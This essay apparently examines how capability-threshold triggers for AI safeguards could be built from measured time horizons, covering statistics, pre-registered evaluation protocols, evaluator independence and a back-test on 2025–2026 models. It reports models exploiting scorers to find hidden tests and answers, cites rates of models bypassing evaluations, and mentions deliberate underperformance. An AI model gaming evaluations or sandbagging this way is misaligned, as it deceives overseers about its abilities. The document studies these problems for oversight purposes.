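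new odds = old odds × P(finding if above) / P(finding if below)

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implied a probability of about 8% that the model's time horizon was above a danger threshold of 40 hours. A company that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm acts when that probability reaches 10%, so on the horizon alone it waits. Suppose an outside evaluator then finds that the company's research has sped up by at least half. The reviewer judged in advance that this finding would have a 60% chance if the model were above the threshold and a 20% chance if it were below. Because the finding is three times as likely above the threshold, it triples the odds from 0.087 to 0.26. The probability rises to 21%, and the company starts the safeguard.

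If the evaluator finds no such speed-up, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or 0.5, and the probability falls to about 4%. Both ratios come from invented probabilities, and there have been too few models to estimate them from experience. The decision is not very sensitive to them, though, because any ratio above about 1.3 would take this company past 10%. A reviewer whose prior expectations had put the probability at 1% would need a ratio of 11 to reach 10%, and a single finding about research speed is unlikely to be that strong.

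Multiplying ratios works only if the findings are independent once the reviewer knows which side of the threshold the model is on. Three independent findings with a ratio of 3 each would raise a probability of 8% to 70%. If all three were different summaries of the same benchmark scores, the probability should rise only to 21%. Anthropic's speed-up figure relies partly on benchmarks much like METR's tasks, so it should get a smaller ratio than evidence from real work would.

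Conduct mostly changes how bad a miss is. Suppose that after a series of break-ins, the reviewer concludes that an unprotected month is twice as likely to end in catastrophe as previously thought. The horizon has not changed, and the probability stays at 8%. But a miss is now 18 times as bad as a false alarm instead of nine times, so the company should act once the probability reaches about 5%, and it starts the safeguard.

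### More evidence, more excuses

Every additional indicator is another chance to find something reassuring. Suppose a model is dangerous and each indicator has a 20% chance of making it look harmless. With five independent indicators, there is a 67% chance that at least one will do so. In November 2026, a company that wanted to dismiss a long horizon could have accurately cited the useless evaluation designs, the 25% success rate on one kind of code, an expenditure horizon of at most $3,300 and Ord's lower estimate of the speed-up.

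The objection is correct about indicators that a company combines informally after seeing the results. It is weaker if overriding indicators can only start a safeguard and never prevent one. But this rule would cause more false alarms. With five overriding indicators that each fire wrongly 5% of the time, 23% of reviews would have at least one false alarm. With only two, research acceleration and serious misconduct, about 10% would. A 10% rate is tolerable for monitoring and extra security work, but a halt to training should also need support from the horizon or its replacement.

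For confirming indicators, likelihood ratios help prevent a company from counting only favourable results. If its policy lets slow research progress lower the probability, the same line has to state how much fast progress would raise it. An indicator should not be in the trigger if the company can't name a result that would count against it. If the company redacts an indicator or stops measuring it, the reviewer leaves the probability unchanged so that the company gets no credit for a missing result, or uses the unfavourable ratio if the company had promised to publish.

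## Fixing the measurement protocol in advance

Even without extra indicators, the horizon test leaves a company enough choices to get a reassuring result if it is looking for one. A measurement protocol, the written procedure for producing the horizon figure, removes those choices if the company commits to it before the test. Without that commitment, a company could choose among eight defensible analyses of the same Claude Opus 4.6 runs, going by the figures in METR's March 2026 research note.

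| Tasks counted | Curve | 50% horizon | With noise in human times removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 228 | Own slope for each model | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min |
| All 228 | Shared slope | About 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min |
| Private only | Own slope for each model | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Private only | Shared slope | About 5 h 45 min | 5 h 36 min |

If the action line is 8 hours, two of these results are above it and six are below. Leaving out the public tasks is enough to bring METR's standard figure under the line. A company that saw the table before choosing a method could start the safeguard or not, and defend either decision with a published method. A critic who wanted the safeguard to start could also choose a method that supports starting it. There are good statistical reasons to prefer the shared slope, but a policy can adopt it only before the results come in.

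### Figures that moved after publication

METR's published time horizons have also changed, even though METR has no threshold to stay under. In January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on TH1.1.

| Model | Original suite | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
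| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |

The revision lowered the measured horizons of the oldest models and raised those of newer ones, so growth looked faster. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. The doubling time also determines the action line. With a danger threshold of 40 hours and seven months of lead time and lag, the line falls from 10.3 hours to 7.6. The revision therefore affected the trigger in two ways, raising GPT-5's measured horizon and lowering the line it had to stay under.

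METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to chance. It added and removed tasks, and revised the human completion times for 26 existing ones. METR considers the new suite an improvement but acknowledges that the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The fit should find the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. METR's code had instead maximised

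C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. The β² term penalises steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too flat. That raises the 50% horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. METR made the term negligible by setting C to 100,000, and recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 went from about 14.5 hours to 12, eleven days after METR had first published it. If a trigger had used the best estimate and a line of 14 hours, it would have fired on 20 February and lost its justification on 3 March.

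### Registration in clinical trials

Medical researchers face the same temptation. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten independent outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test. Since 2005, leading medical journals have therefore required researchers to register a trial, including its main outcome, before the first patient enrols.

The results of trials changed as registration became normal. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large American trials of treatments for cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop. Registration also needs someone to enforce it. *COMPare* (Goldacre and colleagues,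 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registered plans and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need correcting.

A horizon trigger can have a main outcome, as a clinical trial does. One task list, one curve and one interval determine whether the safeguard starts, and the evaluator can publish any number of other analyses beside them. The trigger also needs a log that records each test on the day it starts, like the public register of clinical trials. METR's policy is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind". That is sensible for a research group, but outsiders may never learn of a test that produced no such estimate.

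Unlike clinical trials, which each recruit new patients, AI evaluations reuse the same tasks. Dropping the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon, according to METR's note, so anyone who has read it can guess how the same choice would affect the model's successor. Registering the protocol again for each model is therefore much weaker than fixing it once for several models.

### What to write down

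The protocol should name the exact version of the task suite. Without revealing the tasks, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the task files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The protocol should also state what share of the tasks is private at each task length. The public tasks in TH1.1 include all five in RE-Bench, 28 of the 157 in the main collection (HCAST) and one of the 66 shortest, so public tasks matter most at the lengths where a trigger operates.

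The protocol should also specify who is timed to produce the human completion times. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin calls the sample very small and biased towards METR's peers. A protocol can keep an evaluator from shortening every horizon by recruiting faster people for the next suite, although it can't settle who counts as a typical expert.

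Agent software also changes the result. When METR moved from its own testing system, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9 minutes to 6 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates, so part of the variation is noise. But a company that wants a low figure could easily use the weaker software.

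A protocol can remedy this by setting a minimum level of effort for the evaluator. It can list the agents to try, including the one the company's own staff use, on a small development set kept separate from the test tasks. It can also set the number of days for tuning them and require the evaluator to use the one that performs best. The protocol should secure suitable access too, because otherwise a model that refuses a hacking task may look like one that can't do it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a set-up guide. Evaluators should also look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming.

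The protocol can set text and time budgets by a rule instead of a fixed number, since newer models may use far more of both. For example, the evaluator could keep doubling the budget on the development set until a doubling adds less than two percentage points to the success rate.

METR reports six runs per task on its results page and typically eight in the research note, but the difference hardly affects the error. The rule for repeating runs matters more. If staff repeated every failed run once, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as 75%. Staff should repeat a run only if a technical fault was recorded, whether the run succeeded or failed.

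The protocol has to specify the curve, weights, confidence level and resampling method for the statistical analysis, preferably as finished code. The evaluator can test the code on simulated results from an agent with a known horizon of 12 hours. If the average estimate is well above 12 hours, the code has a fault. This check would probably have exposed METR's fitting mistake before it affected a published figure.

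Test dates also need to be set in advance, counted from the day the company first gives a model real work. Otherwise the company could postpone a test until a safeguard would be convenient.

### Runs that exploit the scorer

The treatment of cheating can matter more than all these choices. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in intermediate submissions to uncover one task's hidden tests and, in another task, extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The rule for scoring such attempts changes both the estimate and its interval.

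| Treatment of exploited runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | Over 270 h | None given |

None of the three treatments is satisfactory. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer key, and the other two treatments can't show whether it could have done the tasks without it.

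If the line is set at 14 hours, a trigger based on the best estimate would fire under two of the treatments but not under METR's standard one. A trigger based on the upper confidence bound would also fire under the standard treatment, where that bound is 40 hours, far above the line. Using the upper bound therefore makes the dispute over treatments less important, except for a model whose upper bound is closer to the line.

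METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats. A protocol can therefore require the evaluator to close the loophole, state the rules more clearly and run the task again. If the model still exploits the scorer, the evaluator calculates the result twice, counting those runs first as failures and then as successes. The measurement is valid if both results fall on the same side of the threshold. Otherwise, the default applies.

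Some models exploit the scoring far more often than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in tests by the startup Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% of the time. Gray Swan used its own scenarios, so the rates may not carry over to METR's tasks, but a company whose model exploits the scoring as often as Gemini did would gain a lot from choosing the scoring rule after the test.

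Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating. At METR, language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. These reviewers should not know which model they are judging or how close it is to the threshold that triggers safeguards.

### Training toward the tasks, or away from them

A company can raise its models' measured time horizon without seeing the answers to the test tasks. As *how to game the metr plot* points out, the task topics are public, so a developer could train on similar exercises that it generates or buys from a data vendor. Many of the tasks that take between one and a half and three and a half hours are hacking contests or machine-learning engineering. Companies want to improve at these anyway, so they could raise their results unintentionally. The post does not accuse any company of deliberately targeting the measurement.

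Small gains in average score can raise the measured horizon a lot because there are few long tasks. A commenter on the post points out that Opus 4.5 averaged about 75% on the original suite and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5 had twice the horizon. With 170 equally weighted tasks, that five-point gap is eight or nine tasks.

A trigger reverses the incentive. Training toward the tasks now causes a false alarm that burdens the company itself, so a company that wants to avoid the safeguard has reason to neglect them. The post suggests that something like this may have happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without any intent to avoid a safeguard. Most of the two-to-four-hour tasks it failed were hacking contests, and Anthropic may have avoided training on them because the skill is dangerous. That would be responsible, but it could also hold down the measured horizon while the model's ability to do AI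 research kept growing.

Keeping tasks private makes it harder to train a model toward the test, provided that nobody keeps copies, but it doesn't prevent training away from the test, where a developer neglects the tested skills and the model scores low. METR requires any outside provider of an open model to retain no data from its private tasks, and a protocol should require the same of a developer that runs the tasks on its own servers. To counter training away from the test, the evaluator can report each subject separately and cap each subject's weight in the overall result. The evaluator can also briefly train a copy of the model on public exercises of the neglected kind. If the copy improves quickly, the low score reflected a lack of practice more than a lack of ability, and the higher result should count.

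### Changing the protocol

The protocol should allow corrections, since a ban on them would have preserved METR's fitting mistake. But a company that can make corrections freely can still choose its result, so the protocol should also control when corrections happen and which figure applies in the meantime.

Running the old and new versions of a protocol side by side shows how a change affects the results. In January, METR tested five models on the old tasks with both testing systems and three models on the new tasks with both. It concluded from this that the move to Inspect explained little of the shift in horizons. Such comparisons require old models to remain available. METR could not re-estimate some models because companies had withdrawn them, and it tested two others on the new tasks with the old system before they were withdrawn too. A developer bound by a trigger should keep earlier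 models running for the evaluator.

Staff should make decisions about individual tasks before anyone sees the new horizon, which is the equivalent of unblinding in a drug trial, when the analysts learn who received the drug. If staff look for faults only in the newest model's failures, they will mostly find broken tasks, and fixing those raises the horizon, whereas if they read only its successes, they will mostly find cheating, and correcting for that lowers it. They should review equal shares of both, without seeing the model's name, and close the list of changes before anyone refits the curve.

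Until independent reviewers accept the new version, the stricter of the old and new results applies. TH1.1 raised GPT-5's upper bound, so the new bound would have applied immediately. It lowered Opus 4.5's upper bound from about 20 hours to 12, so a safeguard with a 14-hour threshold would have stayed in force until the reviewers accepted TH1.1. This rule produces some extra false alarms, because either version can keep a safeguard in force. A deadline for the reviewers, perhaps 30 days, limits how long those false alarms last.

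Fixing a bug in the analysis code needs less scrutiny than changing the method. METR publishes its code, so an outsider could have confirmed the March correction within days. Replacing each model's own slope with a shared one changes the method, even if it improves predictions, so the shared slope should apply only to models that nobody has tested yet.

The default for a saturated suite can apply whenever no valid measurement exists. The protocol has to define "valid", or the company can dispute whether a measurement qualifies. Missing the test date, refusing access and losing more than a stated share of runs should all count as having no valid measurement. When METR found no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was a reasonable judgment, but METR made it after seeing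 the results, partly with evidence from the company it was assessing. A trigger should specify in advance any evidence that can substitute for a valid measurement.

### Who runs the test and who may withhold it

In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document promising to work voluntarily with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that this work has no uniform rules, and that the companies have much more power than the evaluators and can decide whom to let in. Mother Jones contrasts the arrangement with the far stricter independence standards for bank examiners.

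Evaluators have begun to write standards themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that developers neither own nor govern their evaluators and have no other significant business with them. Under its conditions, no payment or other reward may depend on the findings, and evaluators keep full editorial control. The letter also calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, free to report where they disagree.

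The Forum's longer standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a company offers an evaluator a much better-paid job during the evaluation, and the evaluator also worries about being invited back.

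An evaluator's hope of being invited back is the hardest of these problems for a trigger, because disclosure doesn't remove it. A contract that guarantees several years of access would help, and so would having a regulator assign the evaluator. Fixing the protocol in advance also helps, because it leaves a compromised evaluator fewer decisions to bias. The main decision it leaves open is how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, so a different organisation should repeat that part on a sample of tasks.

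A developer could also withhold an evaluator's findings. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before it, under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the report. Both sides understood informally that the review was about confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company redacted most of the key evidence, but METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

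The company can have a few days to remove trade secrets, but it should have no control over the measured time horizon, its uncertainty interval, or the statement that the model has reached the trigger threshold. These reveal little that would help a competitor.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, asks developers who publish tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities to explain how they built and scored the tests, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how people performed on them. Most of this also applies to time-horizon measurements. But disclosure cannot replace registration, because a company can report every choice in full and still have made each one after seeing the result. AEF-1 cannot replace it either, because an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still pick a convenient curve.

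### How long a protocol lasts

The most practical objection is that a fixed protocol will be out of date within months. TH1.1 came out in January 2026 and had reached its ceiling by May. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were using different tasks. Anthropic softened its 2023 trigger partly because of a similar concern.

The objection is right about the tasks, but their decline is fairly predictable:

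remaining life = doubling time × log₂(ceiling / longest current horizon)

Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1. With a ceiling of 16 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the suite had 5.7 months of useful life left, until mid-May 2026. METR warned about this ceiling on 8 May. A jump in horizon, like the one with Opus 4.6, can use up much of that life early, especially for a trigger that needs an upper bound, so the expiry date should be well before the calculated date. A new suite can take most of a year to build, so work on the next one has to begin before the current one takes effect.

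The rest of the protocol needs updating much less often. Using longer tasks doesn't change who may repeat a run, how reviewers judge cheating, which result applies during a revision or what a company may redact. A policy can fix those rules for years and assign version numbers and expiry dates to the task list and agent software. New dangers that the suite doesn't cover are a better reason for flexibility, and the evaluator should be free to add tests for them at any time. If those additional tests can start a safeguard but not stop one, the company can't escape a safeguard by inventing a test that its model will fail.

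## A complete trigger tested on models of 2025 and 2026

A complete trigger combines the danger threshold, the action line, the statistics and the protocol in one short document. No company has adopted the following example, and a designer would have to replace its numbers.

1. Danger threshold: The company must have security that can stop a determined thief from copying its models before any of them reaches a true 50% horizon of 40 hours.
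2. Action line: The line is a measured 50% horizon of 8 hours. A figure of exactly 8 hours counts as reaching it.
3. Figures: An outside evaluator reports a best estimate and a 95% interval for each model, using METR's published method on TH1.1 or a registered successor.
4. Stages: When the upper bound reaches the line, the company monitors all the model's internal work, restricts its internet access and plans the security. When the best estimate reaches the line, the company builds the security within seven months. When the lower bound reaches the line, the company trains no more capable model until the security passes an outside inspection.
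5. Companion indicator: If the evaluator finds that the company's models are improving at least 1.5 times as fast as they did before October 2025, the second stage starts whatever the horizon.
6. Protocol: The evaluator registers the tasks, curve, budgets and scoring rules before the first test. The company provides access within 30 days of giving a model its first real work.
7. Default: An upper bound longer than the suite's longest task counts as missing, and so does any result that the company delays or obstructs. If a figure is missing, the first stage starts at once, the second after three months and the third after six.
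8. Standing down: A stage ends only when its figure has been 5 hours or less in two consecutive tests, the second of which includes new tasks. The third stage also ends when the security passes inspection.
9. Decision: The evaluator declares when a stage starts or ends. The company may remove trade secrets from the announcement but may not delay it or change the figures.

The action line is a fifth of the danger threshold. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they take about 8.4 months to grow fivefold. That leaves seven months to build the security and about six weeks to test the model and publish the result.

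Evaluators don't yet have the authority that the last clause gives them. For its test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The agreement was unpaid, and the test was not meant to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies. An evaluator working on those terms could supply evidence for a trigger, but its contract would also have to require it to rule yes or no on each stage.

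### Stronger evidence for costlier safeguards

All three stages use the same 8-hour line, but each compares it with a different part of the interval. If the interval is treated as a probability distribution, the chance that the true horizon has reached 8 hours is about 2.5% when the upper bound is at the line, 50% when the best estimate is at the line, and 97.5% when the lower bound is at the line. A 2.5% chance is enough to start monitoring because the company can switch it off in a day.

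Under the cost-ratio rule, a company that waits for the lower bound to reach 8 hours treats an unnecessary halt as 39 times as bad as a late one. The 8-hour line is a deadline for the security; if danger began there, this weighting would be indefensible. When the lower bound reaches the line, the company almost certainly has less than 8.4 months before its models reach 40 hours, and the halt keeps them from reaching 40 hours before the security is ready. A company that considers a late halt at least as bad as an unnecessary one should instead start the halt when the best estimate reaches 8 hours.

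The first stage includes planning the security because the second stage starts late. When the best estimate is 8 hours, the true horizon is already longer half the time. If the company has chosen suppliers and hired staff by then, it may need less than seven months for the rest of the work.

### Re-testing and standing down

The evaluator tests each new model and retests the company's most capable model every three months, the time in which horizons grow by about 80%. Some events, such as a sharp rise in spending on coding agents, should also prompt an early test. OpenAI reports that a researcher at the 90th percentile of coding-agent use went through $23,000 of usage a day at list prices in October 2026, more than twice the September figure. Higher spending is weak evidence that models have become more capable, but it is a good reason to check.

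A model doesn't usually become less capable, so a lower figure on a re-test mostly means that the earlier one was too high. The release level has to be low enough that chance alone rarely produces a result below it. Suppose a model's true horizon is 8 hours and the random error is as large as it was for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1. If the second stage both started and ended at 8 hours, each new test would have an even chance of ending it. With a release level of 5 hours, that chance falls to about 10%, and the chance that two independent tests both fall below 5 hours is about 1%. Tests that share tasks are less independent, so the second test needs new tasks.

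The gap also protects against changes of method. METR's reanalyses of Claude Opus 4.6 put its horizon both above and below 8 hours, so a company with a single level could have argued for ending the second stage a month after it began. None of the reanalyses gave a horizon low enough to meet the release level, although the lowest, 5 hours 9 minutes, came close. That analysis used only private tasks, removed the noise in human times and assumed that models occasionally fail even trivial tasks.

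A re-test should include the model that set off the alarm. One of the method's main authors points out in a note for METR that errors are somewhat smaller in comparisons between two models. If a newer model and the one that set off the alarm both score below 5 hours, the new tasks are probably harder than their human times suggest, and the evaluator should investigate before ending the stage.

### When each stage would have started

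The back-test applies the 8-hour line to figures that METR published between August 2025 and May 2026. The dates are when METR added each model to its chart.

| Model | Date added | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | First figure to reach 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 August 2025 | Original | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | Upper bound |
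| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | TH1.1 | About 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | Best estimate |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 | TH1.1 | At least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | Lower bound |

The second stage would have started two months after the first, and the third two and a half months after that. GPT-5.2, which METR added on 4 February, would not have started the second stage earlier. Lee describes the Opus 4.6 estimate as twice that of GPT-5.2, which puts GPT-5.2 at about six hours. All three models that would have started a stage came from Anthropic, so a trigger that bound only Anthropic would have had the same start dates.

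The stages had to start in this order, because an upper bound always reaches a line before a lower bound does. With steady growth, an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6 would spread the stages over 13 months, but they all started within five. The upper bounds of earlier models were only about twice their best estimates, so the first stage started later than it would have with a wider interval. The lower bound for Mythos Preview was about half its best estimate, so the third stage started earlier. The best estimate also more than tripled between December and May, which shortened the gap further.

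METR did not believe that the upper bound for Opus 4.5 reflected the model's real ability, and said it would be surprised by a true horizon of more than 20 hours. Some designers would let the evaluator set aside a bound it does not believe. Doing so would have made little difference here, because even the smaller upper bound of about 12 hours that TH1.1 gave six weeks later was above the line.

When a safeguard is ready matters more than when its stage starts. If Anthropic had started building the security on 20 February, it would have been ready on 20 September. A 12-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 40 hours in late August, so the security would have been about three weeks late. It would have been late because the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 took the best estimate to 1.5 times the action line in one step, which used up about two months of the planned warning.

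If the upper bound had triggered work on the security in December, it would have been ready on 19 July, in time for that forecast. Anthropic would have had to halt training of a more capable model for ten weeks from 8 May, instead of the 19 weeks, until 20 September, that would have followed from a February start. Ten weeks is closer to the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November. A designer who expects halts to be expensive therefore has a good reason to start building the security on weaker evidence.

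### With revised estimates

The start date of the first stage changes most when the figures come from TH1.1. On that suite, METR gave GPT-5 an upper bound of exactly 8 hours. The second clause counts a figure of 8 hours as reaching the line, so the first stage would have started in August 2025, more than four months earlier. A trigger that required a figure above 8 hours would not have fired on that figure.

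This result depends on small choices. METR's correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and even a slight reduction would take GPT-5's upper bound back below the line. According to METR's note, averaging human times with arithmetic instead of geometric means would make the averages about 25% longer. If GPT-5's upper bound rose by as much, it would be about 10 hours. No company could have used TH1.1 in August 2025, so a designer who tests a rule only on the revised figures would credit it with four months of warning that nobody would have had.

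Opus 4.5 would have started the first stage in either case. Even if the March correction had lowered the model's upper bound on TH1.1 by the full 20%, the bound would still have been 9.7 hours.

The second stage is less certain. Using only private tasks, or removing the noise in human times, puts the best estimate for Opus 4.6 just under 8 hours. With either correction, the stage would probably not have triggered until Mythos Preview on 8 May. The security would then have been ready on 8 December, too late both for the August forecast and for GPT-6 Astra, whose reported horizon in November was about a working week. Whether the security was ready in time could therefore have depended on METR's choice of tasks. This is the strongest argument in the back-test for using the upper bound to trigger anything that takes months to build.

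Together, the two corrections lower the Opus 4.6 estimate by 56%. The same reduction would put a 16-hour estimate for Mythos Preview at about 7 hours, still below the threshold. However, 16 hours was METR's minimum figure, and nobody knows whether the corrections are as large for that model.

The third stage has almost no margin, because the lower bound for Mythos Preview was half an hour above the line. Capping task lengths at eight hours lowers recent best estimates by 10 to 15%, and the same reduction would put this lower bound between 7.2 and 7.7 hours, below the line. The halt would then have started by default on 20 August, because the upper bound for Opus 4.6 was longer than any task in TH1.1 and had counted as missing for six months.

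### The 80% horizon

No model in the back-test reached an 80% horizon of 8 hours, so a trigger based on the 80% horizon needs a lower threshold. Applying the one-fifth ratio from METR's shared slope to 8 hours gives a threshold of roughly 96 minutes.

| Model | 80% horizon | Reaches 96 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25 min | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 70 min | No |
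| Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 h | Yes |

The best estimate of the 80% horizon would have reached its line on 8 May, when the lower bound of the 50% horizon reached 8 hours, and would have given little warning. The previous record was 20 minutes, shared by o3 and Claude Opus 4 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The 80% horizon grew by only seven minutes from those models to Opus 4.5, and then almost ninefold in less than five months. In August 2025, a commenter on the post could not see how any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon at this success rate. No model did in 2025, but Mythos Preview passed that mark in May 2026.

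### With a 40-hour line

A 40-hour line would suit a danger threshold of 200 hours with the same lead time, or a 40-hour threshold with a safeguard that can start the same day. In the published figures, Opus 4.6 is the first model whose upper bound reaches the line, at 66 hours. But that bound and the 55-hour figure for Mythos Preview are both well beyond TH1.1's longest task of about 30 hours, so they count as missing under the seventh clause.

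The default would then have started the first stage on 20 February, the second on 20 May and the third on 20 August, without any evidence that a model had a 40-hour horizon. Kinniment and colleagues published results with longer tasks on 20 November, so the company would have halted the training of more capable models for at least three months because nobody had published a test with tasks long enough to rule out a 40-hour horizon. That is a long halt to impose for lack of a test, but the company could have avoided it. METR had warned in January that TH1.1 had few tasks that the newest models could not do, and a company facing a halt in August would have had seven months to pay for longer ones. If the default had stopped at the second stage, the company would have had much less reason to pay for them.

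Without the default, the best estimate would have reached 40 hours in November at the earliest, with GPT-6 Astra, and even that is uncertain. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Benjamin Todd, who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's best estimate was only about 40 hours, the lower bound would not have reached the line at all.

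Forecasts would not have helped a company that preferred to wait. Cotra's January forecast implied a 20% chance that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would exceed about 40 hours. Lee calculated in April that models would reach 40 hours in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months.

The companion indicator matters more at the 40-hour line. According to thezvi, METR already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its contribution to the September system card for Opus 5.5. Under the fifth clause, this would have started the second stage about two months before any best estimate reached 40 hours. At the 8-hour line it would have added nothing, because the horizon had started that stage seven months earlier. Success on a company's own research tasks would have been a poor substitute for the speed-up. By October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of tasks that take people four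 to eight hours, so a trigger set at 50% would still not have fired.

### How far to trust the back-test

Two results hold under most of these changes, both with an 8-hour line. The upper bound would have started the first stage no later than Opus 4.5. The best estimate would have started the second stage with either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, unless both corrections to the estimate apply in full. The August 2025 start and the date of the halt depend on margins of a few per cent or less. With a 40-hour line, the results depend almost entirely on TH1.1's lack of long tasks.

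Nobody knows the true horizons of these models, so the back-test can show when a rule fires but not whether it was right to fire. A rule that fired for every model would never miss a threshold, so it would score well if only early warnings were counted. The absence of a catastrophe in 2026 also does not prove that the alarms were false, since the trigger is supposed to fire well before the danger threshold.

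The rule may also be fitted to past results, because anyone who chooses an 8-hour line or a 5-hour release level in December 2026 already knows how Opus 4.6 scored. The back-test is therefore more useful for finding bad rules than for confirming good ones. Retesting Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on a suite with many tasks longer than 40 hours would help, because it could show whether their old upper bounds were much too high. The next few models will provide a fairer test if the company registers its rule before anyone measures them.

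### A reviewer's checklist

- Recalculate the action line from the danger threshold, lead time, lag and current doubling time. If the company's line is higher, ask which of these inputs it changed.
- For each safeguard, find out whether the upper bound, the best estimate or the lower bound starts it, at what confidence level and on which version of the suite.
- Count the tasks longer than the action line that the newest model fails. If there are hardly any, the default will decide the outcome, so read that clause first.
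- Run the trigger on the company's last four or five models with at least two defensible analyses. Mark any safeguard whose starting date moves by more than a month.
- Write down the date on which each safeguard would have worked, and compare it with the earliest plausible date for the danger threshold.
- Check that the release level is below the lowest reasonable re-analysis of the result that set off the alarm.
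- Ask what the company has to do on the day after it misses a test.
- Find the person who can declare that the trigger has fired, and anyone who can edit or delay the announcement.
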